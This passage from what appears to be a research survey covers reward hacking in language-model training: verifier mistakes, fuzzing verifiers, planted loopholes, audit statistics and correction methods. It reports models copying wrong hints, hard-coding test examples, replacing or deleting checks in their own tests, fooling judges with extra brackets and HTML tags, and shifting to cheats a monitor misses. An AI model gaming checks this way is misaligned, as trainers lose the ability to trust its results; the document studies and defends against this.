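The panel identifies the specific criteria that the verifier wrongly credited in an answer, which shows how the verifier goes wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits into three types. In 36%, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the verifier credited something the answer didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The proportions of each type were nearly the same for the weak and strong verifiers, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

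Requiring all three judges to reject a credited answer misses mistakes that only one or two of them notice. Unanimous rejections can still be wrong, because judges share errors, as Kohli found. These judges scored an F1 of about 0.8 against human graders, roughly the level of agreement between human graders.

The panel also applies the same rubric as the training verifier, so it can't reveal mistakes in the rubric. Even after training with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who gave an overall opinion without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, relevant and concise, qualities the rubrics did little to protect.

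Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no panel. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, have the model write ten answers to each question, and calculate the probability it assigns to each answer with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. The signal closely followed the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't indicate when the panel's score peaked. The signal can suggest when to stop training, but it doesn't identify any mistaken credit, and it depends on how the model interprets the rubric.

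Strong judges may be less useful when the answers come from a strong model. In an exploratory test, Zhang had two large models read the small models' programs without running them and estimate the chance that each was correct. Given a correct program and a wrong one that had been rewarded, GPT-5.6 rated the correct one higher about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%, where guessing would give 50%. On programs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written itself, it rated the correct one higher only 62% of the time. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 59% on the same programs, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs rather than from a model judging its own work. Some of the programs counted as wrong may also have been correct but rejected by a faulty extra test, which would lower both figures.

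### Testing the verifier before training

A trainer can also look for the verifier's mistakes before there are any training answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see what breaks. A script generates answers that are wrong in known ways, such as mentioning the right number but concluding with a different one. A lax and a strict version of the verifier both check each answer, and any answer that only the lax version accepts points to a specific bug.

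Ray's lax verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers and the strict ones accepted none, but Ray had deliberately written the bugs into the lax versions, so tests of existing software are more informative. The open-source maths checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right value somewhere in the text without marking it as the final answer. Ray acknowledges that this is a mistake only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the ten, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test cases, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, which checks structured commands to software tools, rejected all 80 of its wrong cases, but only because it could not read any of them.

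Fuzzing reveals kinds of wrong answer that the verifier would reward. Nobody has to label these answers because a script generates them to be wrong. Fuzzing can't show how often a policy will write such answers, and a clean result covers only the cases that the script generated.

Damaging a correct solution gives more realistic cases. Abrich (2026) did this in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* for two benchmarks in which AI agents operate ordinary software. One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. Abrich repeated the last action of the correct solution, so that one coworker got the same request twice. The verifier still passed it because it checked that the right requests existed but didn't count them.

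Abrich repeated the last action in 48 AppWorld tasks, and the verifier still passed 39 of the altered runs. A separate check of the app's records confirmed errors in only six, where the repeat had created an extra payment request or queued a song twice. In the other 33, the repeat had added nothing that the check could count, so they may have been harmless. Adding a test for the number of new records caught all six errors and still accepted the six correct runs. The original verifier rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left out or spoiled part of the requested work, so the loopholes this audit found in AppWorld all involved doing something extra. Abrich designed the alterations after reading the verifier's code, so these counts do not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

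Training can still turn up exploits that nobody thought to test for. *Gaia2* (2026), another benchmark for agents, also tests its verifier on altered solutions known to be valid or invalid. When an early version of the verifier was used as a reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complicated code, which led the language-model judge inside the verifier to accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output fixed the problem.

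### Planted loopholes and forecasts

Researchers who build a loophole themselves can record exactly when a model uses it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small file system to text games such as Wordle. The file system contains a hidden file with the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or, in two-player games, a file with the opponent's instructions. The software logs every use of these loopholes, so researchers can measure how often models use them without a judge or human labels.

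Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on four types of loophole. Averaged across the four types, GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, using a loophole in 8.5% of runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5%. Most models cheated more when the games were harder, and telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. A model's rate on one loophole poorly predicted its rate on another. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs, while GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% of runs and read the opponent's instructions in 60%.

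The log is exact only for the loopholes the designers planted, and because these vary, it is risky to infer from them how often a model uses an unplanned one. The log also counts copied answers that are right, as the earlier tests with leaked solutions did.

Planted flaws are useful for studying how exploits spread. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs with several kinds of biased judge, in which hacking began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner in runs where the behavior the judge favored was more strongly associated with success at the real task during the first 60 steps. This agrees with what Egashira and colleagues found for rewarded phrases. In both studies, measuring the association requires a trusted score.

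Deng and colleagues tried to forecast when a known exploit would become common during training. For each coding problem, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that the model's answer is correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers using these probabilities and then updates the probabilities for all problems, so a hack rewarded on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fitted the update rules to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted when hacks would reach half of all answers in eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model.

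The predicted step was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the eight set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, hacks took over nearly twice as late with these orderings as with four standard ones.

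The simulator predicts when hacks that a detector can already recognise will become the majority, not when an unknown exploit will become visible. The detector is a second checker that combines a held-out test suite with rules about what counts as a hack. In one of the two environments, a program earns full reward by passing the few examples shown in the prompt, and it counts as a hack only if it fails every other test. A program that passes the examples but fails only some of the other tests, as Program C would, goes into the third category, although it is wrong and earns the same reward.

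At first, such ordinary mistakes were much more common than hard-coded answers among programs that passed only the examples, but hard-coding eventually dominated training. Li and colleagues' account would predict this, because hard-coding the examples earns reward on every problem, while a particular mistake earns it on only a few.

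## Auditing a sample of accepted answers

A second checker can prove that some answers are wrong, but it can't determine whether the answers that pass both checkers are correct. An audit can settle those one at a time by having someone who knows what the task requires, such as the person who wrote the median prompt, judge each answer. Audits cost far more than verifier calls, so a trainer can usually afford to audit only a small sample and has to draw conclusions about the rest from it.

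### What each label rules out

Moya and colleagues use an audit label to rule out every compatible assignment that disagrees with it. The median prompt has four accepted programs and so 16 compatible assignments. If the prompt's author says that program C is wrong, eight remain. The label rules out the assignment in which all four programs are correct, so the trainer knows that the verifier accepts errors. But the remaining eight include every possible combination of labels for A, B and D.

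A trainer with extra knowledge can learn more from the same label. Suppose the trainer knows that the author had one of the three definitions of the median in mind. If the audit shows that C is wrong, only the averaging definition is left, so A and B are correct and D is wrong. One audit is enough to identify every error because the trainer already knew that C and D are either both correct or both wrong.

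Without such knowledge, auditing ten of 60 different accepted answers still leaves 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of correct and wrong answers among the other 50. Even if all ten turn out to be correct, the other 50 could still all be wrong. But if only ten of the 60 were correct, the chance of a random sample picking exactly those ten would be about 1 in 75 billion. A random sample can therefore provide strong evidence about how many of the remaining answers are wrong, but none about which ones.

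### How many audits it takes

If a fraction q of accepted answers is wrong, the probability that n random audits find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ:

| True error share | Chance that 100 audits find no errors | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

When the audit finds no errors, the same formula gives an upper bound on the error share. The bound at 95% confidence is the error share at which a sample of n answers would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n. For 300 audited answers, the bound is just under 1%.

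A clean sample never shows that the verifier makes no mistakes. In a run with a million accepted answers, 300 clean audits are compatible with almost 10,000 accepted errors. But the bound on the error rate hardly depends on the size of the run, so 300 audits are about as informative for a million answers as for 20,000.

When the sample contains errors, the proportion of errors estimates q, with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). If 10% of 400 audited answers are wrong, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%. Halving the interval's width would take 1,600 audits.

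Those 400 audits would find about 40 wrong answers. If the run had 100,000 accepted answers, about 9,960 other wrong answers would still earn reward, and the trainer wouldn't know which they were.

These calculations assume that the audits are independent, which is doubtful for answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on the eight answers in a group, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. If accepted errors cluster as strongly, eight answers to one prompt are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, by the same formula that reduced nine judges to about two. Auditing all eight answers to each of 50 prompts would then equal about 85 independent audits instead of 400, and the standard error would be 3.3 points instead of 1.5. Spreading the 400 audits over 400 prompts avoids most of this loss.

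### Auditing some answers more than others

A trainer may want to concentrate the audit on suspicious answers, such as those with a high TRACE score. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 accepted answers. The trainer audits 50 of the flagged answers and finds 20 errors, then audits 45 of the other 900 and finds 2. The raw proportion is 22 out of 95, or 23%, which is far too high an estimate of the error share among all accepted answers because the sample favored suspicious ones.

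Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each error as 1 divided by the probability that its answer was sampled. Flagged answers had a 50% chance of being sampled, so each error among them counts as 2. The other answers had a 5% chance, so each error among them counts as 20. The estimated total is 20 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 80 wrong answers, or 8%.

The weighted estimate is right on average even if the monitor's flags have nothing to do with correctness, though a bad monitor makes it less precise. Moya and colleagues prove a similar result for the audits they use inside the training update, provided that the audit probability of every accepted answer is known and greater than zero. They warn that small probabilities lead to noisy estimates. In the example, one more error among the 45 unflagged answers would raise the estimate from 8% to 10%.

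Weighting cannot correct for answers that have no chance of being audited. Suppose 10% of accepted programs are too long for anyone to review, and 5% of the others are wrong. The overall error share is then between 4.5%, if all the long programs are correct, and 14.5%, if they are all wrong. Auditing more of the short programs would not narrow that range.

### An audit that found no errors

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to turn published maths problems into small programs that generate new versions of each problem and compute the answers. To keep the audit independent, six PhD-level auditors solved the new problems without seeing the code, and a senior auditor settled any disagreement between their answers and the computed ones. The audit tested the answer keys that a maths verifier relies on, rather than a policy's answers.

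The auditors accepted all 209 new versions. If these count as independent draws, the error rate is below 1.4% at 95% confidence. But 60 of the programs supplied two versions each, and a bug in a program could easily make both wrong. Counting each of the 149 programs once raises the bound to 2.0%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that people can use further problems from these programs without review. The audit covered every program but only one or two sets of values for each, so a program that fails on rare values could still have passed.

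A second set of problems did much worse. Here GPT-5 had changed the problems to make them harder, so there was no published answer to test the programs against. A language-model judge had already checked the computed answers, yet the auditors initially accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 problems, or 75%. They found three kinds of fault:

- programs that mishandled boundary cases for whole numbers or fractions
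- questions that could be read in two ways
- values that made the problem trivial

Cheng and colleagues traced each fault to the code, the wording or the permitted values and fixed it there. Another 454 problems then passed, which raised the pass rate to 95%.

Wrong answers are easier to identify when their faults have a common source, because one bad example can lead to many others. For example, once an audit shows that program C is wrong, testing with an even-length list finds the other programs that fail in the same way. This works less well when each error is different. A suspected pattern may not mark wrong answers, so it also needs to be checked by auditing a random sample of the answers that match it.

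### The answers change during training

An audit's results apply to the policy that produced the sampled answers, and the verifier's error rates can change as training changes that policy. One judge described in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined this effect with 15 language models and about 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model solved the problems and judged solutions from all 15, without seeing the correct answers. Stronger models' errors were much harder to catch, while their correct answers were only slightly easier to recognise. Judges rejected more correct answers when the problems were hard, but difficulty did not consistently change how many wrong answers they caught. The study compared separate, finished models, not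 one model during training.

A verifier that catches fewer errors does not necessarily have a higher error share, because a stronger policy also makes fewer errors. The table applies the two catch rates to a hypothetical policy, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct answer:

| | Start of training | Later, with modest progress | Later, with more progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, p_G | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
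| Wrong answers caught | 68% | 17% | 17% |
| Acceptance, p | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Error share, q | 24% | 26% | 17% |

The error share rises slightly in one case and falls in the other, while acceptance is nearly the same in both. A trainer could not determine which case applied from an audit done at the start of training, even combined with the reward curve.

The trainer therefore has to spread audits over the run, which makes each stage's estimate less precise. Suppose 300 audits are divided equally among ten stages and none finds an error. The average error share over the whole run is then below about 1%. But each stage has only 30 audits, so a loophole that the policy found in the last stage could affect up to 9.5% of that stage's accepted answers. If the main question is whether to release the final model, it makes sense to save more audits for the end.

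### When the auditor is wrong

All these figures treat the auditor's labels as true. Suppose that 1% of accepted answers are wrong, and that the auditor catches all of them but also marks 2% of the correct ones as wrong. The measured error share will be about 3%, and two thirds of the "errors" will be correct answers. If the auditor instead misses half of the errors, finding no errors in 300 answers only shows that the share is below about 2%. Even a small auditor error rate matters when accepted errors are rare, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias.

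Experts do make such mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark of 200 model-written maths solutions that PhD-level experts had labelled step by step. The experts had found no mistake in 42 of them. Nie and colleagues relabelled five of those 42 (12%) as invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. Four contained a false step and one left out half of the proof. One of the false steps was the claim that when a rectangle is divided into smaller rectangles, every dividing line must run all the way across. This fails for one wide rectangle on top of two narrow ones.

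Existing labels are not a safe substitute for new audits. Gupta and Joshi cite reports of errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on the steps of maths solutions.

If the trainer knows the auditor's two error rates, the correction for a noisy verifier also works here. In the first example, (0.03 − 0.02)/0.98 recovers the true share of about 1%. But if the trainer believed that the auditor marked 3% of correct answers as wrong instead of 2%, the corrected estimate would be zero. Having two people judge each answer independently and discuss their disagreements helps with careless mistakes, but not when both misread the task the same way or when the task is ambiguous, as in many of the cases behind Zhang's repeated revisions.

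### Making expert time go further

Nie and colleagues look at a related problem, in which an AI system produces many solutions to a research question and experts have time to read only some of them. A filter should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while losing very few valid ones. Let v be the fraction of solutions that are valid, T the fraction of invalid solutions that the filter rejects, and F the fraction of valid ones that it rejects. For each valid solution that gets through, experts have to read an average of

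1 + (1 − v)(1 − T) / (v(1 − F))

solutions. Their filter, OSVerify, works in two stages. A language model first divides a solution into parts and lists possible errors in the whole and in each part. A second stage then considers each proposed error separately, 16 times over, and judges whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The filter rejects the solution if any one proposed error gets enough votes.

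Nie and colleagues compared this with asking the same model to judge the whole solution 16 times. On problems from the Putnam, a university maths competition, whole-solution voting rejected 38.4% of invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 70.4%, when each could lose at most 5% of valid solutions. Training the second stage raised OSVerify's rate to 89.6%. If 5% of solutions were valid, experts would read about 13 solutions for each valid one with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained version. On average across all the benchmarks, OSVerify sent experts 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer after training.

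The rejection threshold in these comparisons was chosen using the test solutions themselves, which is not possible in real use. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other problems. The untrained OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected no solutions.

The lists of proposed errors could also save time in an audit, because checking a specific objection is usually quicker than searching a whole solution for mistakes. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision, so an auditor needs a rule for which mistakes make an answer wrong.

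Experts never see the answers that this kind of filter rejects. To estimate the share of a verifier's accepted answers that are wrong, a trainer would still have to send experts a random sample drawn from both the answers that the filter passes and those that it rejects.

### How far a judge can replace expert labels

Another way to save expert time is to have a language-model judge label all the accepted answers and use a small expert audit to correct its bias. Suppose the judge marks 8% of 100,000 accepted answers as wrong. Experts audit a random 400 and find that 10% are wrong, while the judge had marked only 7% of them as wrong. The judge's figure was 3 points too low in the sample, so adding 3 points to its 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11% for all 100,000.

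The corrected estimate is right on average, no matter how biased the judge is. Its precision depends on how closely the judge's labels match the experts', which limits how much the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce that number by more than half.

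A simple example shows where a limit of one half on the reduction in audits comes from. Suppose that 90 of 100 accepted answers are correct and that the judge's verdicts are also right 90 times out of 100. The judge is most useful if all ten of its mistakes are false alarms, so that it flags the ten wrong answers and ten correct ones. All 80 unflagged answers are then correct, and half of the 20 flagged answers are wrong. The variance that the judge leaves unexplained is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 without a judge. Matching the precision of 400 audits without a judge would therefore take about 222 audits (400 × 0.05/0.09). The reduction approaches one half as both accuracies approach 100%. If the judge instead misses five of the wrong answers and flags five correct ones, the trainer needs about 321 audits.

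Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were even smaller than their limit allows. The limit is most relevant when the policy is as capable as the best available judge, which is also when the policy's errors are likely to be hardest for the judge to catch. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's two error rates into the estimate. One version allows these rates to differ between groups of answers, since a judge may be reliable on some kinds of answer and not on others.

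The calculation with 222 audits assumes that experts label a uniform random sample. Auditing mostly the answers that the judge flags, and weighting the results to correct for this, could save more labels if the judge misses few errors. But the trainer can find out how many errors the judge misses only by auditing answers it did not flag, and each error found among them would carry a large weight.

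## Using audit labels to correct training

An audit of 400 accepted answers might find 40 wrong ones while thousands of other wrong answers keep earning reward. A trainer may still make those undetected errors rarer. All the answers come from the same parameters, so an update that makes the 40 less likely can also make similar answers less likely. Moya and colleagues call the goal selective control, in which the accepted-error probability p_H falls while correctness p_G does not. They target p_H instead of q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because q can fall while errors become more common. For example, if p_G rises from 0.48 to 0.75 and p_H from 0.12 to 0.15, q drops from 20% to 17%.

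### Why the record cannot guide the correction

Suppose a controller adds a correction u to the ordinary update g_R, so that the parameters move as θ̇ = g_R + u. Proposition 4.3 of Moya and colleagues states that a controller that computes u from the training record alone cannot guarantee selective control under every compatible correctness assignment.

The proof uses the same label swap as before. On the median prompt, only programs A and B are correct if the writer wants the average, and only C and D if the writer wants a member of the list. The record is the same in both cases, so the controller makes the same update. Selective control would require the following:

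| What the writer wants | Probability of A and B | Probability of C and D |
|---|---|---|
| The average | must not fall | must fall |
| A member of the list | must fall | must not fall |

No single update can satisfy both rows. The conflict arises as soon as training starts if the initial policy sometimes produces each pair. As with detection and identification, neither a longer record nor random choices help. The controller could reduce the errors in both cases by making all four programs less likely, but this would also reduce the correct answers.

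### Penalties limit the size of a change

Many trainers already use a safeguard that needs no labels. They penalize drift from the original, or reference, model by subtracting β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Moya and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, if a policy starts at the reference, its divergence from the reference never exceeds (1 − p(0))/β, where p(0) is the initial acceptance probability. The accepted-error probability then can't change by more than the square root of half the divergence.

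If acceptance starts at 0.60 and β is 10, the divergence stays below 0.04 and p_H can move by at most 0.14, so an initial p_H of 0.12 could still rise to 0.26. The same limit applies to p_G, so a penalty strong enough to keep errors from increasing also keeps correctness from improving.

Li and colleagues use the best policy under such a penalty as their baseline. It multiplies the reference probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7.4. A policy that starts with 48% correct answers, 12% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers on a prompt would end with about 73%, 18% and 8%. Errors still make up 20% of accepted answers, but the policy now produces them about 50% more often.

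Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Audit-First VAPO* that clipping and drift penalties can shrink an individual update that points in the wrong direction but can't reverse it.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy exploiting a flaw in the reward often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the parameters would lower the reward a lot. They use a different penalty, the squared length of the reward gradient, to steer training towards flatter regions.

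The test used grade-school maths problems and a weak language-model judge that was given the right answers. Without a penalty, the model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and new HTML tags, and the gradient grew longer as this began. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with a drift penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

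So penalties can help a lot with some kinds of flaw. But Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favor flat regions where the reward is wrong, and that watching the gradient could then be misleading. Moya and colleagues give the extreme example of a verifier that accepts every answer. The reward is then always 1 and its gradient is always zero, so the penalty has no effect, however many answers are wrong.

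They also tried the gradient penalty on their simulated problem with two groups of accepted answers, G and H, at strengths of 0, 1, 4 and 16. When the answers in G were labelled correct, control was never selective at the three lower strengths and was selective less than 25% of the time at 16. When the answers in H were labelled correct instead, control was always selective at 0, more than half the time at 1, and never at 4 or 16. No strength gave selective control under both labellings, so the trainer would still need to know which labelling was true to choose a strength.

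### Projected audit correction

Audit labels can supply that information. Moya and colleagues use them in a method called projected audit correction, which changes each training update as follows:

1. Estimate the gradient of p_H, written h. Each audited answer that turns out to be wrong contributes its score, the direction in parameter space that makes it more likely, divided by its probability of being audited. All other answers contribute zero. The average over every sampled answer is the estimate.
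2. Estimate the reward gradient g_R and remove the component of h that lies along it. Call the remainder h⊥.
3. Subtract λ times h⊥ from the ordinary update, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

In symbols, the correction is

u = −λ · h⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g_R · h / ‖g_R‖²) · g_R

The second step protects correct answers. Correct and wrong programs that pass the same tests share features such as valid syntax, so making the wrong ones less likely can make the correct ones less likely too. Once the correction is orthogonal to the reward gradient, it has no immediate effect on acceptance. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, acceptance is p_G + p_H, so a correction that lowers p_H raises p_G by the same amount.

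A made-up model with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the gradient of p_G is (3, −1) and the gradient of p_H is (1, 1), so the reward gradient is their sum, (4, 0). The component of h along the reward gradient is (1, 0), which leaves h⊥ = (0, 1). With λ = 8, the rates of change are:

| Update | Direction | Correctness | Accepted errors | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | (4, 0) | +12 | +4 | +16 |
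| Correction without projection | (−4, −8) | −4 | −12 | −16 |
| Correction with projection | (4, −8) | +20 | −4 | +16 |

The advantage of projection depends on λ. With λ = 3, the unprojected correction is also selective, with rates of +6 for correctness and −2 for errors. The projected correction is then too weak to stop errors from growing, and they increase at a rate of 1.

### What the theorem guarantees

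Theorem 5.1 of Moya and colleagues gives conditions under which the correction works. It makes three assumptions:

- **Regularity.** The probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and p_G and p_H both stay above zero.
- **Coverage.** The policy never produces an accepted error outside the audited set.
- **Corrective strength.** The ratio ‖h⊥‖²/p is always at least κq, for some fixed κ above zero.

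Under the first two, the log odds of an accepted answer being wrong change at the rate

ż = (s_H − s_G) · g_R − λ‖h⊥‖² / (p·q·(1 − q))

The first term is the growth pressure from the verifier's reward, the sum of hack bias and leakage multiplied by p(1 − p). The second is the effect of the correction. When the second term is larger, the error share falls and correctness rises. p_H itself falls only when λ‖h⊥‖² exceeds h · g_R, which requires λ > 4 in the two-parameter example.

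The third assumption adds a bound on the error share over time. If the growth pressure never exceeds D, then

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Suppose the error share starts at 0.5, λκ is 2 and D is 0.4. The bound is about 0.11 at time 1 and approaches 0.05. If D were 8, the bound would approach 1 and give no useful limit. Computing D and κ exactly requires the true labels. Moya and colleagues had these in their simulations, and the error share stayed below the bound. A trainer would have to estimate both D and κ from audits, and the value of κ has to remain valid as the policy changes.

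The coverage assumption is unrealistic for a language model, which can produce a practically unlimited number of wrong answers. With partial coverage, the correction still works against all accepted errors if h⊥ computed from the audited errors points in broadly the same direction as h⊥ computed from all of them. In the simulations, auditing a larger fixed share of the answers left fewer errors at the end. When the policy was a small neural network, errors remained common if that share was low.

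Random auditing does not need a fixed set, because the weighting makes the estimate of h correct on average, although the estimate from any single batch can point in the wrong direction. The reward gradient must also be estimated, so in practice the correction changes acceptance slightly, though larger batches reduce this effect.

False negatives weaken the guarantee. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the correction can make accepted errors rarer and accepted correct answers more common but still lower total correctness, because rejected correct answers decline faster than accepted correct answers increase.

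### A language model with a misleading hint

Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and a sequence of six digits to convert. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, for example, the sequence 121221 becomes 122112212112. An answer is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. The prompt also contains a twelve-digit hint with at least one mistake in the first ten digits and none in the last two, so a model that copies the hint earns full reward for a wrong answer.

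Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects, so it already knew how to produce all three. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with and without the correction, using two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the final models on 32 new prompts. The table gives average percentages of all test answers:

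| | Correct | Accepted errors | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| GRPO alone | 2.2 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Projected correction, every accepted answer audited | 97.2 | 1.7 | 98.9 |
| Projected correction, half audited | 93.9 | 5.2 | 99.1 |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 95.2 | 4.4 | 99.5 |
| Unprojected correction, every accepted answer audited | 98.4 | 1.2 | 99.7 |
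| Unprojected correction, half audited | 97.2 | 1.9 | 99.1 |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 96.1 | 3.4 | 99.5 |

Acceptance ended at about 99% in every run, so a trainer who saw only the final reward could not have told the best models from the worst. GRPO alone also failed from a second starting point, where correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

With a quarter of accepted answers audited, the projected correction used an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 when all of them were audited. It raised correctness from 30.5% to 95.2% with those 72 labels. Both versions of the correction made correct answers more common and accepted errors rarer in every seed and at every audit rate.

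The unprojected correction finished ahead of the projected one at all three audit rates, but the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. It also learned more slowly. With full auditing, its correctness on a separate set of prompts was 65.6% after five rounds and 90.0% after ten, compared with 85.0% and 98.1% for the projected version. In four of the five seeds, acceptance under the unprojected correction was below its starting value after five rounds before recovering later. The projection was designed to prevent this drop. On this evidence, the projection speeds up learning but doesn't improve the final model.

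The runs also depart from the theorem because the strength of the correction varied. Moya and colleagues rescaled the correction at each step to be at least as long as the ordinary update. This also let it act when all the answers in a batch earned the same reward, a case in which GRPO has no learning signal.

The success with full auditing is unsurprising. The verifier rejects only wrong answers, so a trainer who audits every accepted answer knows which answers are correct. Subtracting all of h from the reward gradient leaves the gradient of p_G, the gradient a perfect verifier would have given. The results with a quarter of the answers audited are more interesting, but the task was unusually favorable in several ways.

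Copying the hint was the main way to earn reward for a wrong answer, and it worked on every prompt, so a label on one copied hint was informative about nearly all the other errors. The wrong programs that Zhang found in ordinary coding runs differed from task to task, so labelling one of them would probably reveal less about the rest. A program computed the labels, so they were exact. A human auditor who consistently marked some correct answers as wrong would train the model to avoid those answers. Every accepted answer also had a chance of being audited, so no type of accepted error was excluded from the audits.

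### Where to spend the labels

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies a simpler remedy than Moya and colleagues' method, which is to change the reward of each wrong answer that an audit catches. Moya and colleagues did not compare the two. The 2026 paper uses larger models than theirs, Qwen3-4B on programming problems and Qwen2.5-3B on arithmetic puzzles. Both models already exploited the weak verifier in about a quarter of their answers when training started.

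An audit achieves more when it catches an accepted error in a GRPO group where few answers pass, because the error does more harm there. In the earlier group, where two of eight answers passed, each accepted answer had an advantage of +1.73. If seven of eight pass, the advantage is only +0.38. In a comparison over three seeds on the programming problems, starting the audit with groups where few answers passed suppressed the exploits with half the labels.

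Hu and colleagues use trusted labels to decide which updates to apply. Their controller can accept a proposed update, skip it, or consult a second verifier and apply the update only if the two verifiers agree. The trainer runs several candidate rules for making this choice on a calibration set before looking at the true labels, then picks the rule that applies the most updates while keeping the share of harmful ones below a target.

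With a small model on grade-school maths and a target of 8%, the chosen rule applied 41% of the updates, of which 7.0% pointed the wrong way. That was 2.6 percentage points lower than with the same number of updates picked at random. The rule limits the harm from wrong rewards but does not undo it, and the calibration needs fresh labels whenever the policy or the verifier changes.

### Errors that the auditor cannot detect

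A different problem arises when audits miss some kinds of cheating entirely. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The model returns both its solution and the test that checks it, and it earns full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number appears only once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. Their monitor detected every replaced test but none of the other cheats.

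Without any intervention, the model replaced the test in most of its answers. When the researchers penalised every detected cheat, it stopped replacing the test and instead learned to delete the check, in about 26% of answers. The size of the penalty made little difference. The model cheated in 28% of its answers in total, but a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen high reward and no cheating, and would have preferred this model to those trained with the other standard methods.

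Ward and colleagues therefore leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to decide which parameters each answer updates. They add two sets of new parameters to the model, called "retain" and "forget". An answer that the monitor flags updates only the forget set, and any other answer updates both. After training, they delete the forget set. They also train the retain set on its own with separate programming problems, so that the model still works after the deletion.

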